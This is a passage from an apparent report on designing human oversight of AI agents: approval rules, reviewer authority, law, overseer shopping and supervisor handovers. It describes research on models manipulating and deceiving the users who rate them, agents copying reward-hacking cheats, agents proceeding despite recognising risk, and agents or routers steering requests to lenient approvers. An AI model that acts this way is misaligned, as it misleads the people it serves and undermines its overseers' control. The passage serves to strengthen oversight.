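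Models were also less cautious when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. In a second test, they handled the same situations using simulated tools and could stop to ask the user at any point. All ten asked less often than in the first test, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropping from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But the result is a good reason to have separate software enforce approval requirements, since an agent that recognises a risky action may still go ahead with it.

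Explicit rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. They also made the right choice every time in a smaller set of decisions adapted from a retail customer service test.

These were easy cases, because the model had all the facts it needed to apply the rule. An agent at work might try to follow "never change a production database" and still damage one it mistakes for a test copy. Anthropic lists this kind of honest mistake among the main reasons agents take dangerous actions. So it helps to pair a written rule with labels or access controls that identify the systems it protects.

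Pochampally's results also suggest testing an automated check on pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether a file went to the trash or was permanently deleted, before trusting its overall accuracy. A crude program that looked for a few dozen phrases agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 such pairs. Pochampally wrote the program after seeing the scenarios, to show that a good agreement score can be misleading.

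### How much power to give a reviewer

A check that can overrule others may also make good decisions worse. Ali (2026) studied this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* by having one language model make a choice and another review it. In one set of tasks, the first model picked one of seven packages of public projects. A package had to stay within a budget and serve enough people from a protected group, and the best was the one with the greatest total benefit among those that did both.

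Ali compared two rules for when a reviewer's recommendation became the final decision. With broad authority, it always did. With an evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke one of the conditions and that the replacement didn't.

| Original choice (96 tasks each) | Reviewer with broad authority | Reviewer with evidence gate |
|---|---|---|
| Already the best | Spoiled by Qwen3-8B in 57 tasks and by Mistral-Small-24B in 39 | Never spoiled |
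| Met the conditions but wasn't the best | Changed to the best by Qwen in 49 tasks and by Mistral in 84 | Never improved |

The gate lost almost nothing when the original choice broke a condition. It protected good choices and blocked improvements by design, so what the experiment adds is the size of each effect. Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how often the original choice is already right. Among choices that meet the conditions, let π be the share that are already the best. For Qwen, the gate gives more correct results if

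59.4π > 51.0(1 − π)

which holds when π is above 46%. For Mistral, which was better at finding improvements, π has to be above 68%.

Telling the reviewer that it could leave a decision alone didn't reliably help. In another set of tasks with that option, Qwen left all 48 correct choices alone, but it also didn't improve any of the choices that met the conditions and could have been better. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones.

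These were two small models working from tables with a known right answer, so the percentages are weak evidence about people or stronger models. The principle still seems sound for setting a minimum protection. A check should be able to block a payment if it can show that the amount exceeds the limit, but if its only objection is that another supplier seems better, it should refer the decision to a person. The rule also has to be right, since Ali points out that a gate built on an incomplete rule will very reliably protect the wrong outcome.

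### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the providers who develop them and the deployers who use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

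The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They are otherwise largely free to organise their supervisors as they choose.

Neither article requires two supervisors to apply the same standard. A company could employ both A and C and comply, as long as both were competent. C's catch rate of 10% might be evidence of incompetence, but the articles set no minimum rate. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, comes closer to setting a minimum. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system itself can't override, but not for limits that a supervisor can't override.

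The Act has one strict rule about how many people must check a system's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. If their mistakes were independent, two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, while two people like C would catch 19%. The protection therefore still depends heavily on who the two people are.

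None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay is partly because the technical standards companies need are late. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system unless a company uses it for one of the listed purposes.

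Singapore's framework covers agents directly, but the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance. Under the version updated in June 2026, the organisation defines which actions need approval, and users can then add their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The system should refuse an action by default if no supervisor can be reached or if no policy covers the action.

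The framework doesn't require equal standards either, though it does recommend looking for "outlier" supervisors whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, because their oversight may have failed. That is a sensible reason to investigate, but in a team that approves nearly everything, the outlier may be the only person who reads the requests.

### Common rules and differences between judges

American federal courts provide some evidence on whether common rules make decision-makers more alike. Sentencing is slower and more serious than approving an agent's actions, but the sentencing rules resembled a minimum standard with limited discretion above it. From 1987, guidelines gave judges a range of prison terms for each combination of offence and criminal record. The top of a range could generally exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater. Judges could sentence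 outside the range only for limited reasons until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges with similar caseloads. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the early years of the guidelines, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants, found that differences between judges doubled after the guidelines stopped being binding.

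Binding rules seem to reduce differences between judges' sentences, and making the rules advisory seems to increase those differences again. This supports setting minimum protections that supervisors can't override, rather than defaults that they can. But differences remained even under binding rules. Judging by the figures, the average sentence also rose from about 29 to about 35 months as judges became more consistent, and greater consistency doesn't show that the new sentences were better.

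Yang also found that prosecutors appeared to choose charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly according to which judge had the case. Some of the judges' discretion had moved to the prosecutors. Discretion could shift in a similar way with AI agents. If a minimum protection covers "production" systems, whoever assigns that label has a good deal of power over what the agent may do.

### Exceptions, workarounds and false reassurance

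A floor will sometimes forbid the right action. If a faulty program is filling a live database with corrupt records, the quickest remedy may be a deletion that the floor forbids. An experienced engineer may know that the deletion is safe, but the rule was written months earlier, without that knowledge. In the bail study, the skilled judges also did better than the algorithm because they could depart from its advice.

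This is a reason to keep outright prohibitions few and to allow exceptions. Someone other than the supervisor should grant each exception, for one task and a limited time, and the system should record who granted it and why. Terminal 3's payroll credential has some of these features, since it covers a single monthly run and the agent's authority ends when that run does. In the case of the database at 3 a.m., the organisation also needs somebody on call who can grant the exception.

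People also get around rules that annoy them. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tiresome permission requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks.

A floor can survive some evasion. Suppose that the cap on auto-approval raises a supervisor's safety margin from *m*₀ to *m*₁, but a share *x* of harmful actions moves to a tool that nobody supervises. The cap still helps if

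*x* < 1 − *m*₀/*m*₁

For B, the cap doubles the margin from 0.24 to 0.48, so it does more good than harm as long as fewer than half of the harmful actions escape supervision. A stricter rule that raised the margin only from 0.48 to 0.50 would do more harm than good if just over 4% escaped. This is a reason to prefer floors that stop a lot of harm with few interruptions, and an automated check has an advantage over more approval requests here.

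Green (2022) raises a more fundamental objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. After surveying 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on such oversight, Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and often override it when it is right. Requiring human oversight can then make things worse by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting blame from those who chose it to the person operating it.

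Green's example is a facial recognition system in Detroit that led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man. The companies behind it blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who decided to adopt it more responsible than the detective.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 report in the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch series, also says that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't serve to deflect accountability. The evidence on agents supports this. An organisation that makes C approve every deletion meets a requirement for human oversight but stops only one harmful deletion in ten, and C is on record as having approved the other nine.

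Green was writing about algorithms that advise officials and are supervised by people one decision at a time. A prohibition built into the system, or an automated check with a known catch rate, avoids part of Green's objection because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. But these protections can also give false comfort. A company could point to its automated check, as governments point to their human reviewers, even if nobody has tested the check on the company's own systems.

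Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. A private company running a coding agent has little need for public approval, but it could adopt the rest by counting a supervisor's approval as a minimum protection only after tests with planted problems have shown what that supervisor catches, and by naming the manager who is responsible when the minimum protections fail.

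## Assigning approvals so that nobody can pick the most lenient supervisor

Supervisors will still disagree about many risky actions that the institutional floor leaves to them. If the person or agent that wants an approval can influence who answers, they can steer the request to the supervisor most likely to approve it. This is called overseer shopping, and it can make the most lenient supervisor's standard the standard for everyone.

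A worker can choose a lenient supervisor, for example by forwarding the agent's request to a colleague who usually says yes. An agent, or the software that routes its requests, can learn who tends to approve and send requests to them. After one supervisor refuses a request, the worker or the agent can also send it to another.

An agent can resend a refused request without intending to get around the refusal. Suppose an agent asks at 5:50 p.m. to delete an old backup, and the supervisor refuses because nobody has checked the newer one. The agent does other work, finds that the disk is still full, and asks again at 6:10, when someone else is on duty. The new supervisor sees a reasonable request to free up space and approves it.

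### What the choice of supervisor is worth

Suppose three supervisors would approve a given risky request with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If software picks one of them at random, the chance of approval is

(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.33

If the requester always picks the most lenient supervisor, it is 0.6. If the requester can keep asking until someone approves, the request fails only when all three refuse. With independent judgements, the chance of approval is then

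1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.75

Asking everyone beats asking the most lenient supervisor because the other two occasionally approve something that the lenient one refuses.

That advantage disappears if each supervisor approves only what every more lenient colleague would also approve. Of 100 such requests, the most lenient supervisor would approve 60, and the other two would approve 30 and 10 of those 60, so trying all three would succeed 60% of the time.

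The approvals of supervisors on real teams probably fall somewhere between complete overlap and independence. In Pochampally's study, one student would have let the agent act in 47% of the scenarios and another in 49%. At least one of the two would have done so in 58%. That figure would have been 49% if the stricter student had approved only scenarios the other also approved, and 73% if their answers had been independent.

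Random assignment achieves little without a rule on repeated requests. Suppose software picks the first supervisor at random and the requester may then try one other, also picked at random. The chance of approval rises from 0.33 to 0.58 if supervisors judge independently, or to 0.50 if the stricter supervisors approve only what the more lenient ones would also approve.

### Choosing a judge

American federal courts have had this problem for years, although with litigants who have lawyers rather than workers in a hurry. *Get in, Litigants* (Nair, 2025) distinguishes forum shopping, or choosing a favourable court, from judge shopping, or choosing the individual judge. Picking a court with ten judges improves a litigant's odds, but a litigant who files where a single judge hears every case knows who will decide.

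Between January 2021 and October 2024, Texas sued the federal government more than fifty times. It filed almost two thirds of those suits in court divisions where one judge heard at least 95% of cases. When a judge in Victoria asked why the state was filing there, its lawyer said "because of our experience with you". Federal law allows this because it leaves case assignment to each court's chief judge and doesn't require it to be random.

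In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to limit judge-shopping. Its new policy calls for random assignment across a whole district when a civil suit seeks to block or compel government action, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). But the policy is a recommendation, and Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) predicted that districts would adopt it selectively. The federal court in Massachusetts adopted a version in February 2025, CBS News reports. The federal court in northern Texas was still assigning cases by division in September 2026, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026).

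Daniel and Alex Klerman studied lawsuits over immigration policy under the Biden and Trump administrations. In their abstract, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), they conclude from limited evidence that the voluntary policy against judge shopping hasn't curbed it. This is unsurprising, because a court that attracts shoppers can decline to adopt a voluntary rule. They recommend assigning cases of national importance at random across the country. An organisation would similarly need a single rule for assigning approvals across all teams whose supervisors can approve the same action.

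Patent cases show what can happen when a court adopts random assignment. The law firm Goodwin (2022) reports that the Western District of Texas received 3% of the country's patent cases in 2018 and 24% in 2021. Nearly all of the 2021 cases went to one judge in Waco, Alan Albright. In July 2022 the chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be spread at random across the district's judges. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* reports that Albright still received 127 of the district's 308 patent cases in the following months. An equal share among twelve judges would have been about 26. Much of the excess came from an exception that sent new cases to Albright if they were related to older ones. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes how patent owners later moved to a different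 Texas court and filed large numbers of cases there.

*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) argues that plaintiffs choose judges for their procedures as well as their leniency. A worker may likewise prefer a supervisor who answers within a minute, regardless of how strict that person is. Getting all supervisors to answer faster would remove some of the temptation to choose among them, though some are presumably fast because they don't read the requests.

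The same article predicts that piecemeal reforms will fail and suggests giving both sides some ability to choose the judge. This would be hard to copy in an approval system, because the customer whose records are at stake usually doesn't know about the request. A privacy or security team would have to choose on the customer's behalf.

### Changing auditors and ethics boards

In accounting, opinion shopping means looking for a different auditor who will approve the accounts when the current one probably won't. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* examines this even within a single audit firm, where a client can get a different partner. Switching partners is the closest parallel to asking another supervisor on the same team.

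A going-concern warning is an auditor's statement that a company may not survive. The American Accounting Association describes a study in which distressed companies that had received such a warning could improve their chances of avoiding another by changing auditors. Companies that changed auditors to avoid a warning also had more misstatements in their accounts. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that companies more often revised their accounting estimates in ways that raised reported income after they changed auditors. The companies that made these revisions were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

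But some clients who switch may be looking for a more accurate auditor. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) used American data from 2000 to 2017 to study companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. Those that avoided a warning by moving tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and to choose offices that gave few false warnings. Their later earnings figures were also of higher quality than those of companies that moved without avoiding a warning.

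A change of approver isn't proof of evasion. A worker who takes a refused database request to the database engineer may get it approved because the engineer understands it better. An organisation can only tell whether workers are evading refusals by checking whether actions approved on a second attempt cause more trouble than other approved actions.

Institutional review boards, which approve research on people, provide weaker evidence. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported a few cases in which researchers or their sponsors, unhappy with one board's review, had gone to another without telling it about the first. The inspector general recommended requiring sponsors and researchers to tell boards about earlier reviews. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered such a rule but dropped it in 2006 (*Institutional Review Boards*). Most of the 55 comments it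 received reported little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice, and many raised concerns about extra work. The FDA concluded that the practice either didn't happen or wasn't enough of a problem to justify a rule.

However, without disclosure a board often can't tell that another board has already reviewed the research. So people who have never knowingly seen board shopping can't reliably say how common it is. For the same reason, an organisation won't learn much by asking its supervisors whether they receive requests that colleagues have refused.

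A single board can also decide for every site in a study. The National Institutes of Health has required this for multi-site research since 2018. ACRP's *What Can Institutions with Local IRBs Do to Prepare* (2024) describes an FDA proposal to extend the requirement to research that the FDA regulates, with the sponsor choosing the board. With the three supervisors, allowing only one decision lowers the chance of approval from 0.75 to 0.6. To lower it to 0.33, the organisation also has to stop the requester from choosing who decides.

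### Whether agents adapt to the person who judges them

Evidence from simulations suggests that models can learn to treat people differently depending on how easily those people give approval, but no published study appears to show a deployed agent choosing lenient supervisors.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users gave high ratings to responses that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from the context and behaved badly only towards them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model often helped, but in one setting it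 led to subtler manipulation.

These users were simulated, and their descriptions gave the model clues about which ones it could influence. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually know nothing about the paid annotators who rate them, so they can't target individuals. But an agent that can read a supervisor's profile could adjust the wording or timing of its requests to suit that supervisor.

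*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that a model that understands someone's values and biases could tailor its persuasion to that person. The paper presents this as a warning rather than an experimental result. Keeping supervisor profiles out of the agent's reach still seems sensible, because random assignment doesn't protect against an agent that can make any supervisor more lenient.

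Routing software can cause similar problems even when no model is trying to persuade anyone. *FABRIC* (2025), a framework for generating synthetic training data for agents, includes a scenario in which an agent sends each request to the "best-fit approver" and updates its routing using feedback. After a rejection, it may ask for clarification or send the request elsewhere. The agent chooses approvers based on workload and urgency, and the scenario doesn't mention leniency. But a router that learns to minimise the time until approval will send more requests to people who approve quickly and rarely refuse, even if its designers never intended that.

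A lenient approval can also affect agents that had no part in the request. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code couldn't pass, and were told not to tailor their code to it. In one experiment with teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

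To check whether the acceptance itself mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what was recorded about it. Agents copied the cheat in 96% of cases when it was recorded as accepted, and in 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

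These experiments aren't direct evidence of overseer shopping, because the agents weren't choosing whom to ask, and automatic tests or an AI reviewer usually made the decisions. But they suggest that the arithmetic for a single request may understate the damage, because if one supervisor approves a prohibited shortcut and other agents can see the approval, some may treat it as permission.

### Random assignment among qualified supervisors

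The approval system can assign each request to a supervisor, so that the requester can't choose one. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents in large companies, the permission policy attached to each tool determines the approver. The system also stores an exact copy of the proposed action and runs that copy after approval, so the agent can't change the details in between. An organisation could add random selection by having the policy name a group of supervisors for each kind of action and having the system pick one at random.

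The main drawback is that a randomly assigned supervisor may know little about the subject. Two of the first four patent cases filed after the change in western Texas went to a judge who hadn't had one in nearly 20 years on the bench, according to Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance*. Albright had worked on patent cases as a lawyer, so some plaintiffs may have wanted his expertise. The Judicial Conference accepts this drawback. It wants judges to remain generalists, and it also wants to deter courts from assigning cases by judges' perceived abilities.

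An organisation that runs an agent has less reason to accept random assignment among all supervisors. Suppose the supervisor with a 0.1 chance of approving the risky request is the database expert. Choosing at random among all three, instead of always asking the expert, would more than triple the chance that a risky database request is approved. It is better to choose at random among people who have passed planted tests on the kind of action being requested.

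If only one person qualifies, everyone will know who will answer. This is acceptable if that person got the role through test results, not because requesters preferred them. A small team can also share supervisors with another team. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* recommends something similar for divisions with a single judge.

Sending related requests to a supervisor who already knows the task is efficient, but the patent cases show how much a related-case exception can weaken the assignment rule. One option is to limit the exception to a single task and let the system, not the requester, decide which requests are related. The requester also shouldn't be able to wait for a lenient supervisor's shift. If only one person is on duty at night, high-risk requests that aren't urgent can wait until more supervisors are available.

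### What happens after a refusal

A refusal could bind every other supervisor, but then mistaken refusals would also become final. Suppose the same three supervisors approve a harmless request with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A senior expert approves 10% of risky requests and 95% of harmless ones. If all judgements are independent and the system chooses the first supervisor at random, the results are as follows.

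| After a refusal | Risky requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal is final | 33% | 88% |
| The requester may try one random colleague | 58% | 99% |
| The requester may appeal to the senior expert | 40% | 99% |

Making refusals final would block 12% of harmless requests. The other two rules would let nearly all of these through, but appeals to the expert would let through far fewer risky requests than the remaining rule.

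That advantage depends on the judgement of the expert who hears appeals. If the expert approved 60% of the risky requests that were appealed, 73% of all risky requests would get through, which is worse than allowing a second try with a colleague. The expert should therefore take the same planted tests as everyone else, however senior they are.

Appeals could also overload the expert. If 10 of 1,000 weekly requests were risky and the agent appealed every refusal, the expert would receive about 122 appeals a week, only about 7 of them over risky requests. An organisation might allow appeals only where a delay would cause serious problems, and otherwise expect the agent to change its plan.

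Any rule about refusals needs a definition of a repeated request. The courts have a similar problem, because a plaintiff can drop a case once and file it again. As Lawfare notes, some district courts automatically send the refiled case back to the original judge, but others don't. An approval system could return a repeated request to the supervisor who refused it. If that person is off duty, the request could wait or go to appeal.

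The system should compare requests by what the actions would do, because an agent can reword a request or split one large deletion into ten small ones. But if it matches requests too broadly, a newcomer's refusal could block an expert's routine maintenance. A refusal should also lapse when the reason for it no longer applies. In the backup example, the agent should be able to ask again once someone has checked the newer backup. The supervisor should see evidence of that check, not just the agent's claim.

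Under a gentler rule, the second supervisor is still free to decide but sees the earlier refusal and the reason for it. In the backup example, that would probably have been enough. It should also take much less effort than it would have taken ethics boards, because the approval system already has the information. The risk is that an expert will defer to a less knowledgeable colleague's refusal. For high-risk actions, the expert could record a provisional answer before seeing the refusal, then explain any disagreement with it. This takes longer but preserves some of the value of an independent judgement.

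Supervisors need to see earlier refusals, but other agents may be better off not seeing the refused method. Vaid's results suggest that some agents will copy it even when it's marked as rejected. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work from the shared record would prevent this. Until someone does, it seems safer to tell the agent that made the request why it was refused and keep the details out of any memory that other agents can read.

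The system shouldn't choose who receives a request based on each supervisor's predicted probability of approving it, or on substitutes such as past approval rates or time to approval. A specialist may approve more requests in their own field simply because they can tell which ones are safe, so this rule could make some expertise harder to recognise. Planted tests are a better way to find such specialists.

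## Handing a running agent from one supervisor to another

An agent often keeps working after its supervisor's shift ends, so someone else has to take over tasks they didn't see begin. Hospitals do this with patients every day. McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, quote a definition of handover as transferring information "along with authority and responsibility". If an agent adapts to its supervisor, the settings that determine when it asks for approval may also change at the handover.

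Suppose supervisor B hands an agent to supervisor A at 6 p.m. B allows deployments (releases of new software to the systems customers use) without approval as long as they are reversible, but A wants to approve each one. Three tasks are running, and two requests are unanswered.

### The handover checklist

| What A needs to receive | In this case |
|---|---|
| Running tasks, with the next risky step of each | The agent will deploy a new billing program at 6:40. It is also copying old invoices to new storage and running tests overnight |
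| Standing permissions | Reversible deployments run without approval. The agent may also restart the billing program, which B allowed this afternoon for this task only |
| Pending requests | To install an outside software package, and to give a contractor access to a test database |
| Recent refusals, with reasons | B refused to let the agent delete the old invoices, because nobody had checked the copies |
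| Known doubts | The new billing program was slow in testing, so B planned to watch it for ten minutes and reverse the deployment if payments failed |
| Profile in force | B's, which requires approval for packages but not for deployments |

Software can fill in most of this from the agent's log, but not B's doubt about the billing program unless B wrote it down. That doubt is what A most needs to know about at 6:40. The list of refusals matters because the agent may ask A for something B has just refused.

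B should leave the two pending requests for A, with a note, rather than clear them at 5:58 so that A starts with an empty queue. Decisions made just before leaving are likely to be careless.

Standing permissions need the most pruning. Yan found that rules people wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model. Those people were at least using their own rules, whereas A would be relying on rules that B wrote for B's way of working. A also needs a way to cancel standing permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change or withdraw permissions they had already granted, but few of the systems in the literature did. The permission to restart the billing program should expire when that task ends.

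### What hospitals gained from a fixed format

The best evidence on handovers comes from I-PASS, a format for doctors changing shifts. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

The main study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), compared the six months before and the six months after nine North American hospitals introduced I-PASS on children's wards. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, and harm caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Harm not caused by errors hardly changed (3.0 before and 2.8 after), so healthier patients probably don't fully explain the improvement. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with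 2.4 before.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals and several specialties (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The table also includes an earlier single-hospital study and two later ones. The Argentine study was a randomised trial, and the others compared periods before and after the change.

| Setting | Measure | Without I-PASS | With I-PASS |
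|---|---|---|---|
| Children's wards in one hospital, using a forerunner of I-PASS | Errors per 100 admissions | 33.8 | 18.3 |
| Children's wards in nine hospitals | Errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| 32 hospitals | Major harms from handovers, per doctor per year | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 32 hospitals | Minor harms from handovers, per doctor per year | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| Family medicine in one community hospital | Errors per 100 admissions | 6.0 | 2.2 |
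| Six children's intensive care units in Argentina | Preventable harms per 1,000 patient-days | 60.4 | 60.4 |

In the Argentine trial, staff followed the format more closely after training, as they did elsewhere, but patients suffered just as much preventable harm, though the trial was too small to rule out a reduction of about a quarter. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that handovers were still better after 18 months but detected no significant change in readmissions.

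The 32-hospital figures are based on harms that doctors reported in surveys, and several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. In the 2014 study, three of the nine hospitals showed no significant improvement. The hospitals also introduced workshops, observation and feedback along with the format, so it is unclear which part helped. McCarthy and colleagues reviewed ten studies and concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm.

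That is enough to justify a fixed format for handing over an agent, since using one takes only a few minutes. Having the receiver repeat the main points back seems especially worth copying. In the 32 hospitals, the share of handovers in which the receiver gave a good summary rose from 31% to 83%. A, who is taking over from B, might say, "The billing program goes out at 6:40. I'll watch payments until 6:50 and reverse it if they start failing." If A can't say this, B will find out before leaving.

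Hospital error rates don't carry over to agents. Most agents can pause during a handover, while a patient's illness continues. But an agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, so a summary that is accurate at 6:00 may be out of date by 6:15. Hospitals also have nothing quite like a supervisor profile, since a patient's body doesn't behave differently when a more lenient doctor comes on duty.

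### The drone lost near Nogales

An aviation accident is a closer comparison for mismatched settings. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the border, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains how a transfer of control stopped the engine.

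The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle.

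When the first console froze, the pilot switched control to the second, which had been operating a camera. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers first by pushing the second console's lever forward, but the pilot skipped the checklist. The lever was still in the middle position, which had been harmless for the camera but cut off the fuel and shut down the engine once the console controlled the aircraft.

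The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The second console's main display wasn't showing engine data, and the alarm used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard it and thought the satellite link had dropped. The Safety Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* reports that the pilot took over from a colleague at 3 a.m. and described that briefing as normal, but then switched consoles in a "hurry". A good briefing between supervisors therefore isn't enough if the software changes the settings separately.

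The problem had occurred before, in July 2004, when the engine of a similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped after control passed from one position to another. That crew managed to restart it. After the Nogales crash, designers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers were set differently. This is a better remedy than another reminder to use the checklist, because it works when the pilot is in a hurry.

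One crash and one near miss are too few to show how often mismatched settings cause trouble, and other failings contributed at Nogales, including an inexperienced pilot and a console that had frozen nine times in three months. Still, an agent handover could easily go wrong in the same way, because a permission that is safe while B is watching can become dangerous when A takes over and isn't watching.

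### Four rules for the profile

At 6 p.m. the system could keep B's profile, load A's, apply the stricter of the two, or return to the organisation's default. Under the stricter option, an action runs without approval only if both profiles allow it. Suppose A's profile and the organisation's default both allow packages without approval, but the default requires approval for deployments.

| Rule | Deployment at 6:40 | Pending package request |
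|---|---|---|
| Carry over B's profile | Runs without approval | Waits for A |
| Load A's profile | Waits for A | May run without anyone having looked at it |
| Take the stricter of the two | Waits for A | Waits for A |
| Return to the default | Waits for A | May run without anyone having looked at it |

If the system carries over B's profile, A may first hear of the deployment when customers complain that they can't pay. B was willing to let it run because B planned to watch it, but B has gone home.

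Under the other three rules the agent asks A at 6:40. The request looks like any other deployment, and A will know to worry about slow payments only if B mentioned them. A can then approve the deployment and watch, or hold it until B is back. If A is in a meeting, the deployment waits, which does little harm here but could do more if the new program fixed an urgent fault.

If the software rechecks pending requests against the new profile, it may release one that B was deliberately holding back, such as the package request. A pending request should stay pending until a person answers it, whichever profile comes next.

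We can compare the rules over many actions using the earlier figures for A and B. Of 1,000 actions, 10 are harmful. A's profile sends nine of those to the supervisor and B's sends four, and both people refuse 60% of the harmful actions they see. Suppose also that the default sends seven of the harmful actions to the supervisor, and that A's profile requires approval for 300 harmless actions, B's for 100 and the default for 200.

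| Rule | Questions, B to A | Harmful actions that get through | Questions, A to B | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over the old profile | 104 | 7.6 | 309 | 4.6 |
| Load the new supervisor's own | 309 | 4.6 | 104 | 7.6 |
| Take the stricter of the two | 309–379 | 4.4–4.6 | 309–379 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Return to the default | 207 | 5.8 | 207 | 5.8 |

Reversing the direction of the handover swaps the results of keeping the old profile and loading the new one, so neither is always the more cautious choice. Under the stricter rule, the number of questions depends on how much the two profiles' approval lists overlap. The agent asks 309 questions if everything on B's list is also on A's, and about 379 if the lists are unrelated.

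These figures leave out interruptions, which matter a great deal for B. If B watches the actions that run without approval and stops half of the harmful ones in time, B's safety margin is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54

This is the same as A's margin, with a third of the questions. When A takes over with B's profile and doesn't watch, the margin drops to 0.24, because the agent still has a permission that was reasonable only because B was watching.

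None of these rules helps much if the new supervisor is C, who approves nearly everything. In that case, the choice of supervisor matters far more than the settings they inherit.

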